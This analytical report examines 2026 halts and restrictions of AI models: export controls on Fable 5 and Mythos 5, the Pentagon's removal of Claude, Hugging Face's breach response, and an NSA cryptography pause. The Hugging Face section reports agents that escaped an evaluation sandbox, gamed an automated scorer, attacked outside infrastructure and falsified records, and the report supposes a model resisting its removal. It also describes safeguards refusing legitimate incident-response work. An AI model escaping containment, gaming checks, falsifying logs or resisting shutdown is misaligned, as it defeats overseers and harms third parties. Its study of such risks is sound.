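The same argument does not apply to Mythos 5. Its users already had the abilities that the classifiers were meant to block, so they did not need a jailbreak. The only reason to withdraw the model was the risk that a vetted organization would pass it to a hostile government, and the company that had worried officials no longer had access.

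### What users and defenders lost

The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, and the first organizations to regain Mythos 5 waited two weeks. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had received access through Project Glasswing. Some NSA staff may have kept earlier versions of the technology. The order was meant to keep the model from foreign military intelligence, but it also cut off some American analysts, which is the clearest reported loss to defenders.

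Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US on June 23 over losing access to Fable 5. It called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That allegation is hard to reconcile with three days of use, since Legion had presumably run its business without Fable 5 until June 9. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been using the model, but he did not say that any patient's care had suffered.

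The older Claude models made good fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 had already been answering requests in place of Fable 5 whenever a classifier flagged them. Nobody had to improvise a manual procedure. Customers had to use Anthropic's second-best public model instead of its best. The difference could be large on long and complex tasks, but they had been working without Fable 5 a week earlier.

Security experts predicted much greater harm. On June 14 a group led by Stamos sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, arguing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening and more than 80 by the next day, among them security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Stamos told Axios that Chinese attackers were stockpiling software flaws and that defenders were racing to repair them.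 In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), AI Village, which helped draft the letter, predicted that volunteer programmers would suffer most. Attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster and faster, and many open-source software maintainers, including many who are not US citizens, use AI to keep up.

These predictions are plausible, but they came too early to rest on measurements. The later news reports also contain no measurements, such as a count of late repairs or of break-ins that the missing models would have prevented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss but gives no figure. The damage would be hard to measure because an attacker may exploit an unrepaired flaw months later, and nobody can say which flaws the models would have found in those 18 days.

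The letter probably overstated what defenders lost with Fable 5. The model's classifiers already sent most direct security questions to Opus 4.8, and the signatories recalled that its strict guardrails had become a joke among security specialists on launch day. Defenders mainly lost help with ordinary programming, including the repair of faulty code. The complaint fits Mythos 5 much better, because its users had no public equivalent and some had been building their work around this class of model since April.

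The order also did political damage that outlasted it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. European politicians renewed their calls for models of their own. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought AI companies might become less open with the government. Companies that find flaws in a partner's model may also hesitate to report them, now that they have seen that a warning can lead to such an order. That would be a serious loss, because officials can act on a dangerous jailbreak only if somebody tells them about it.

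### The staged return

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked him what would end it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem.

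Eight days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He had found safeguards adequate for "certain trusted partners", as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

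The version without cybersecurity safeguards came back before the version with them. That sequence makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using the model. Anthropic knew which organizations belonged to Project Glasswing, but it could not check the nationality of each member of the public. The June 26 exemption also covered the approved organizations' foreign employees, whom the first order had shut out.

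Commerce could have written that exemption on June 12. The administration had already approved 111 organizations for Mythos, and officials who distrusted the 50 or so later additions could have left them out. Vetted defenders would then have kept Mythos 5 while the government examined Fable 5, so their two weeks without Mythos 5 were mostly avoidable.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The administration could claim vindication, since Amodei had reportedly refused to fix the problem until the order forced him to. But the fix did little to reduce the danger, because Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, much as Moussouris had warned. Days after the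 model's return, some users reported that it performed worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's other commitments may prove more valuable. It promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to have a team monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale's four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The first is close to measuring the share of the harm that a halt would avert, and Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on it by Anthropic's own tests.

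None of these measures required an 18-day shutdown for every user, but a 90-minute deadline left little time for anything else. Training the classifier took about two weeks. In the meantime, Anthropic could have sent nearly all requests involving software flaws to Opus 4.8, as it already did with most questions about biology and chemistry. This would have irritated programmers, but they could still have used Fable 5 for everything else. It would have been a *graduated response*, which starts with mild measures and becomes more severe only if they fail. Officials could fairly answer that they had asked for a fix and Anthropic had refused, so some compulsion was necessary. But export controls are designed to determine who may receive a product, so they are a clumsy way to make a company change one.

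As conditions of the models' return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use of the models and work with the government on future releases, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Under an executive order of June 2, developers may in theory still choose whether to show new models to the government before release, but Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

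## Removing Claude from the US military

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. The US military had been using them since 2024, whereas customers had Fable 5 for three days before losing it. Trump gave the military six months to stop.

### A contract dispute

The order arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, not from a malfunction or an attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled largely in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025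 the department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree to supply it without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump issued his order, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

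The department later gave a security reason, in a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government stopped defending that claim in the California case. Anthropic has no access to the models running on the department's systems, so it can't alter them, shut them down or read what users ask. The government instead argued more narrowly that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found this concern reasonable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also defends the department, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

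That is a reasonable objection to a supplier, but it did not require anyone to remove Claude quickly. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it, so it could have kept the version it had already tested and refused new ones while it looked for another supplier. This would have dealt with the risk from future versions with little disruption, though some risk would have remained because tests can miss a hidden behavior. The law required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available. He said that none was, but the California court found nothing in the record about which milder measures the department had considered.

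### From six months to seven

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2, after the order, it told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The military had much more to remove because it used Claude widely on classified and unclassified networks, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). CBS News reported that commanders would have to take Anthropic's AI out of systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Those systems also include plenty of paperwork and analysis, so this does not mean Claude controlled any weapons.

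The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, but a March 6 memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, allowed 180 days, until September 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that she sent an almost identical memo on April 2, which restarted the count and moved the deadline to September 29. Davies also allowed exemptions for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

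Officials had sounded more confident in public. Trump wrote that "we don't need it", and Hegseth promised a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the order. But after a backlash it hastily added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

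The military could keep using Claude during the phase-out. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep providing it, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. It is less certain whether Claude played a part in particular operations after February 27. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* does not establish that Claude was one of those tools. But news reports cited by the California court indicate that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, while the rest of the department had orders to remove the company's models.

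The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. The California court suspended the government's orders on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier but can't forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law, and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. The Pentagon was still removing Claude that day, four days before the deadline, and it is unclear whether it finished on time. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United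 States Department of War*.

### Why a model is hard to remove

The first difficulty is finding where Claude is used. Software companies buy components from one another, so a contractor may use a program without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, more than four months after the president's order, asking them to report every use of Claude by August 1 and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory can be complex. The instructions also took time to reach lower levels of the military. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21.

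Next, the replacement needs permission to run on the same networks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top secret projects, and it needed separate security authorizations for its cloud service. A rival that already has such approvals can start much sooner, but one without them may be unable to install its model for a year or more, even if the model is better.

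The software around the model also has to change. A program might use Claude to extract ship names and positions from thousands of messages and pass the results to a mapping tool. Its developers may have spent months adjusting their instructions until Claude used the right format and left the position blank when it was missing. A new model might guess the position instead. The map would then look complete, so the error may be harder to notice than a crash. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defense contracts. The associations had an interest in stressing the cost, but the work they described is to be expected when a model is replaced.

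The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with people's answers and baseline results. They have to test a rival's replacement the same way, and Claude's earlier results may be a poor guide because the new model can fail where Claude did not. Testers who skip this step to meet a deadline may replace Claude, whose faults are known, with a model whose faults they haven't found.

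### When staff no longer do the work unaided

The remaining fallback is for people to do the work themselves, as long as they still can. The best-known evidence that they may lose the ability comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the colon. The clinics then switched it on for some days and off for others, at random, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived.

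Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups. They also lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking.

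One of the study's results is a reason for caution. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. If they had only lost some unaided skill, the tool should have made up for it on those days. Busier clinics or different patients could explain the drop both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the tool's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

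A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their percentages are not comparable with the Polish ones.

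| Doctors | Before AI | AI period, tool off | AI period, tool on | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | – | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | – | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the changes in the Norwegian doctors' results from before to after was statistically significant, but some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, which may have made them less attentive when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had to manage without it, as staff do after a halt, so their results are a better guide to the effects of a halt. They suggest that experts who lose a tool will soon work about as well as before.

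Neither study covers people who have stopped doing a task altogether, or who never learned it. An analyst hired in 2025 may never have learned to do the work unaided. Removing Claude could also leave too few analysts for the volume of reports. Suppose ten analysts with Claude read as many reports as forty did without it, and the other thirty have moved to different jobs. If Claude is then removed, three-quarters of the reports will go unread, even if the ten have lost none of their skill.

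### Dependence as an excuse

This reasoning can become an argument for never halting any model, because halting does more harm as people build more programs on the model. A developer that wants protection from regulators then has a reason to embed its model as deeply as possible, and customers who never prepared a fallback get the most time before a halt. People who think a dangerous system should be halted regardless of what depends on it can add that the operators accepted this risk when they built on the model.

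The Pentagon case gives this fear some support. The deadline slipped, and the exemptions favored the users who were least able to manage without Claude. But dependence delayed the deadline by only about a month, and the department kept removing a model whose abilities its own secretary had praised. That is only modest reassurance, because the officials in charge were angry with Anthropic and wanted Claude gone. A regulator trying to halt a popular product over a disputed test result might give in much sooner.

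Making operators bear all the consequences of a sudden halt is also flawed, because much of the harm would fall on other people, such as a soldier who needs a timely warning but did not choose the software that produces it. The better answer is to limit dependence before an emergency. A department could refuse to use a model for any essential task until its staff had shown they could do without it for a week, and could keep a second supplier's model approved and tested on the same network. It should repeat the exercise with several offices at once and measure the results. The Polish clinics had regular days without AI, but nobody would have known that detection had fallen on those days if the researchers had not measured it.

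Removing a model gradually costs less than switching it off at once, but some of the danger remains until the removal is complete. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million a month. Switching it off today would cost $400 million in disrupted work. Phasing it out evenly over six months would cost only $50 million in disrupted work, but about half of the danger would remain on average, adding $300 million of expected harm. The phase-out is slightly better, at $350 million in total. If the monthly risk were 2%, the phase-out would total $650 million, and the model should be switched off today.

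The Pentagon chose a phase-out, which suggests that officials thought the risk of sabotage was small compared with the harm a sudden stop would cause. If they had expected sabotage, they probably wouldn't have given Anthropic six months' notice and ordered it to keep supplying Claude.

When the model itself is the danger, a schedule like the Pentagon's also removes it in the wrong order, because exemptions for the most critical work keep it running longest where a failure could do the most damage. Operators should first cut its connections to weapons, networks and other software, and let it continue only with work that people can check. Those steps are not enough if the model is deliberately misleading its users, because its answers can do harm without any such connection. A model that could recognize its planned removal might also use the remaining months to prevent it. In that situation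 only an immediate halt would work, and Anthropic could not carry it out remotely. The department would have to find and stop each copy itself, and in July some of its contractors were still working out where they used Claude.

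## Incident responders whose AI tools refused to help

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating a break-in when the safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked its requests. The models were still running, but for the people trying to find out what the intruder had taken, the effect was much like a halt.

### The break-in

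Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack carried out entirely by AI agents, with no person directing them. The agents got in through the systems that process datasets, collected login credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and a pattern across several of those alerts revealed the attack.

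To work out what the intruder had done, the team then set AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of an expert panel, reports that this took about a day, while similar work once took three or four. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Rob T. Lee wrote for SANS Institute that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure anyway, because the agents had left behind test code that looked just like an intruder's hidden tools.

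On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents were behind the break-in. It said it had been measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards removed, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model escaped from the test environment. OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face published its account.

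Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

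### What the safeguards blocked

Incident responders who ask a model to analyze an attack have to show it the attack. Hugging Face's requests contained large amounts of malicious code and real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the text alone, because a criminal who wants a malicious program explained or improved can paste it in and claim to be investigating it.

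Hugging Face did not name the models. The Stack pointed to Anthropic's statement two weeks earlier that a request had to look "very clearly safe" to pass Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. A log full of attack commands would fail that test at any company.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

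*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay from the security company Cisco, says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face has not said by how long. The blocked requests were for log analysis, not for the monitoring that caught the intruder, and the team still finished faster than it could have by hand. The refusal probably did Hugging Face little harm, because the company works with open-weight models every day and has the hardware to run them. A water utility without that experience or hardware might have spent days reading logs by hand, without knowing which stolen passwords still worked.

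### How a restriction can increase the harm

A restriction on a model stops only the people who obey it or have no substitute. Suppose attackers and defenders both use a model until its developer blocks all security work. Let s be the proportion of attacks that go ahead anyway, because the attackers have something equally good, and let d be the extra damage per attack because defenders respond more slowly. Damage that used to total 1 now totals s × (1 + d), so the share averted is

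a = 1 − s × (1 + d)

and it turns negative once s is greater than 1 / (1 + d). The table uses invented values. The middle column describes defenders who have no fallback, and the last column describes defenders who have a good one.

| Attacks that go ahead anyway (s) | Share averted if d = 25% | Share averted if d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 0 | 16% |
| 90% | −12.5% | 5.5% |
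| 100% | −25% | −5% |

If 90% of attacks go ahead anyway, the restriction does some good when defenders have a good fallback and harm when they have none. The formula also covers a complete halt, but d is usually larger because a halt cuts off vetted defenders too, as happened with Mythos 5 in the June recall.

Nobody knows the real value of s, but it appears to be high for models below the very best. Bianco writes that after the leading providers banned them, state-sponsored attackers moved to models they ran themselves. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) relays an assessment that GLM-5.2 is on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the most capable models, s may be much lower. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that no criminal could obtain, and restricting such models can avert a good deal of harm while their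 lead lasts. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

Several commentators drew broader conclusions from the case. David Sacks, who had defended the June recall of Fable 5 over a gap in its cybersecurity safeguards, now wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, told Forlini that responders need tools they can use without anyone's permission. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) sees a risk that restrictions meant to make people safer are making them less safe.

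Hugging Face itself was more careful. It wrote in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. The attack supports that caution, because it came from models whose safeguards OpenAI had removed. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally places around its models could cut their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the second result may overstate their effectiveness, but even a much weaker effect would have been useful.

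Keeping OpenAI's evaluations stopped for longer would have prevented this intrusion. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The company rebuilt the affected server in July and resumed the evaluations, although its incident leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing. Waiting until somebody understood would have delayed a test that had no customers and taken nothing away from defenders, so d would have been zero. People who want dangerous systems stopped regardless of what depends on them are right about this case. OpenAI later paused some training and wrote a rule for pausing activity when staff cannot quickly dismiss a severe alert.

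### Access for vetted defenders

A provider that can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a responder can check who is asking. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders and urged others to apply. In August it reorganized the program, called Daybreak, into two tiers and conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, covers incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained for authorized attacks on a client's own systems and for advanced vulnerability research.

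Red allows far more hacking help than Blue or ordinary access. OpenAI tested the tiers with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue may still be useful in an emergency, because reading an intruder's log is a different task from planning an intrusion. OpenAI's announcement gave no completion rate for incident response, the figure Hugging Face would have needed.

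The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards even for Blue users, according to OpenAI's help page for the program. A responder in that tier therefore has to use an older model or risk a refusal. OpenAI reviews every application and may reject it. Even after approval, the reduced safeguards are off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user must then switch them on. A team that has never practiced these steps could lose time on them during an incident.

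Anthropic's general models still "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced three tiers of vetted access in October. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says the lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and is open to individual researchers, while only organizations can apply for the tier that permits simulated attacks. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data. This makes misuse easier to investigate, but it gives up one advantage Hugging Face saw in GLM-5.2, that the stolen credentials stayed in-house.

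Neither program is much help to a victim who applies on the night of the attack. Lee's advice was that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He helped write a post-mortem of the incident, which drew on more than 50 security leaders, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026). The post-mortem recommends testing a capable open-weight model in advance. Once a team has installed one, no government can withdraw it by sending the developer a letter. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals have pushed security vendors toward using several models at once and running open-weight ones themselves.

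### When giving defenders access backfires

Vetted access gives attackers a reason to steal approved users' accounts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. Small organizations are harder to protect. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that hospitals, schools and water utilities often can't run such models and may have to rely on outside service providers, which then take on more of the oversight. Attackers already abuse the remote-management tools that such providers use, and this abuse accounted for 26% of detections in one security company's data.

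Under the formula, a small amount of leakage can undo the benefit of a vetted program. If half of attacks go ahead and d is 25%, the share averted is 37.5%. A vetted program that lowers d to 5% raises the share to 47.5%. But if the program also leaks enough access that 60% of attacks go ahead, the share falls to 37%, slightly worse than with no program.

Reducing safeguards is risky even when the user is honest, because the defender is then running a model under some of the conditions that led to the July attack. OpenAI acknowledges risks "from misuse or misalignment" and advises customers to keep security agents away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to review risky actions before they take effect. That advice is sound, but OpenAI had believed its own test environment was highly isolated.

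If one of the models Hugging Face first tried was OpenAI's, some of the blocked requests asked a model possibly related to the attacker to explain the intrusion. There is no evidence that the model would have covered anything up. But Wijk and colleagues found that the attacking agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified material. The agents did this on a small scale and to fool the scorer, but false records would also mislead an investigator.

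Outside investigators have had the same problem. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". A responder can reduce the danger by using a model from a different developer, checking a sample of its findings by hand, and replacing any machine whose history remains in doubt, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, so it avoided using an OpenAI model only by luck when it chose GLM-5.2.

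### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers have gained speed. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that fast automated attacks make ordinary weaknesses more damaging to defenders, because agents can try more routes and replace the failed ones sooner. The SANS panel found no new techniques in the attack, only persistence and scale. One panelist, Rich Mogull, thought no adversary had yet deliberately directed a model in this way. But Forlini writes that earlier in July the security company Sysdig had reported what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, so experts disagree about whether criminals have started using models this way.

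Defenders have also become faster and are finding many flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Project Glasswing's many discoveries had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That admission is unusually good evidence because it runs against the company's interest. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders still have a limited time before advanced attack capabilities spread widely, but OpenAI sells the tools it wants them to buy in that time.

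Other experts doubt that attackers will soon gain a large advantage over defenders. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several who think companies can control most of the danger by monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behavior. Hugging Face partly supports this view because it caught the intruder within days, but nobody had told the agents to be stealthy, and they were noisy and repetitive. Agents instructed to avoid detection would be a harder test, and the defenders' record against them is still unknown.

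## The request to pause AI research on cryptography

Safeguards like those that blocked Hugging Face's investigators restrict finished models. In the autumn of 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to intervene earlier, by stopping the research in which models discover new ways to attack. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request was to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA.

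### What the companies found, and whether they stopped

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

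OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the news reports on December 5 with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They neither announced nor denied a pause, and cited an argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

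Stronger evidence of a pause came two days later. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic also published new cryptographic results on November 30, so either the pause did not cover that work or the company had finished it earlier.

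### One discovery for attackers and defenders

In most encryption on the internet, each party has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it keeps secret. The two are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one should take an impossibly long time. A cryptographic weakness is a flaw that lets someone do it faster.

Attackers can use the faster method to read messages or forge signatures, and defenders need it to learn which ciphers to abandon and how large the keys of the others must be. Stolen software tools can become useless once everyone installs a patch, but a mathematical shortcut works against every system that uses the cipher until the system's owner replaces the cipher or, where this helps, moves to larger keys.

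A weakness can be important before anyone can exploit it. The best publicly known conventional attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for public keys, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method took 2⁸⁸ steps, the same machine would need about ten years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, even though nobody could yet use the method to read an encrypted email. Further improvements might soon cut the time to days.

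The weaknesses are still secret. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside experts' guesses. One expert inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Another heard from a source he trusted that the P-256 curve had been broken in the cryptographers' sense.

Research that Anthropic published in July more clearly helped defenders. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures. The model took about 60 hours to find it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, was still evaluating HAWK, so no production system depended on it. Had the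 attack been found ten years later, HAWK might have been protecting software updates worldwide.

### Why replacing a cipher takes years

As with Claude in the military, the first task is to find every place that uses the old cipher. Both ends of a connection must support the replacement, so a bank cannot drop the old cipher until its customers' phones and its suppliers' servers can use the new one. Some equipment has the old cipher built into its chips, and that hardware must be replaced.

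Replacing a weakened cryptographic algorithm can take decades, as the history of SHA-1 shows. SHA-1 condenses a file into a short fingerprint, which can then be digitally signed in place of the whole file. Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published a serious weakness in it in 2005, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. NIST has given the US government until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 25 years after the weakness was published.

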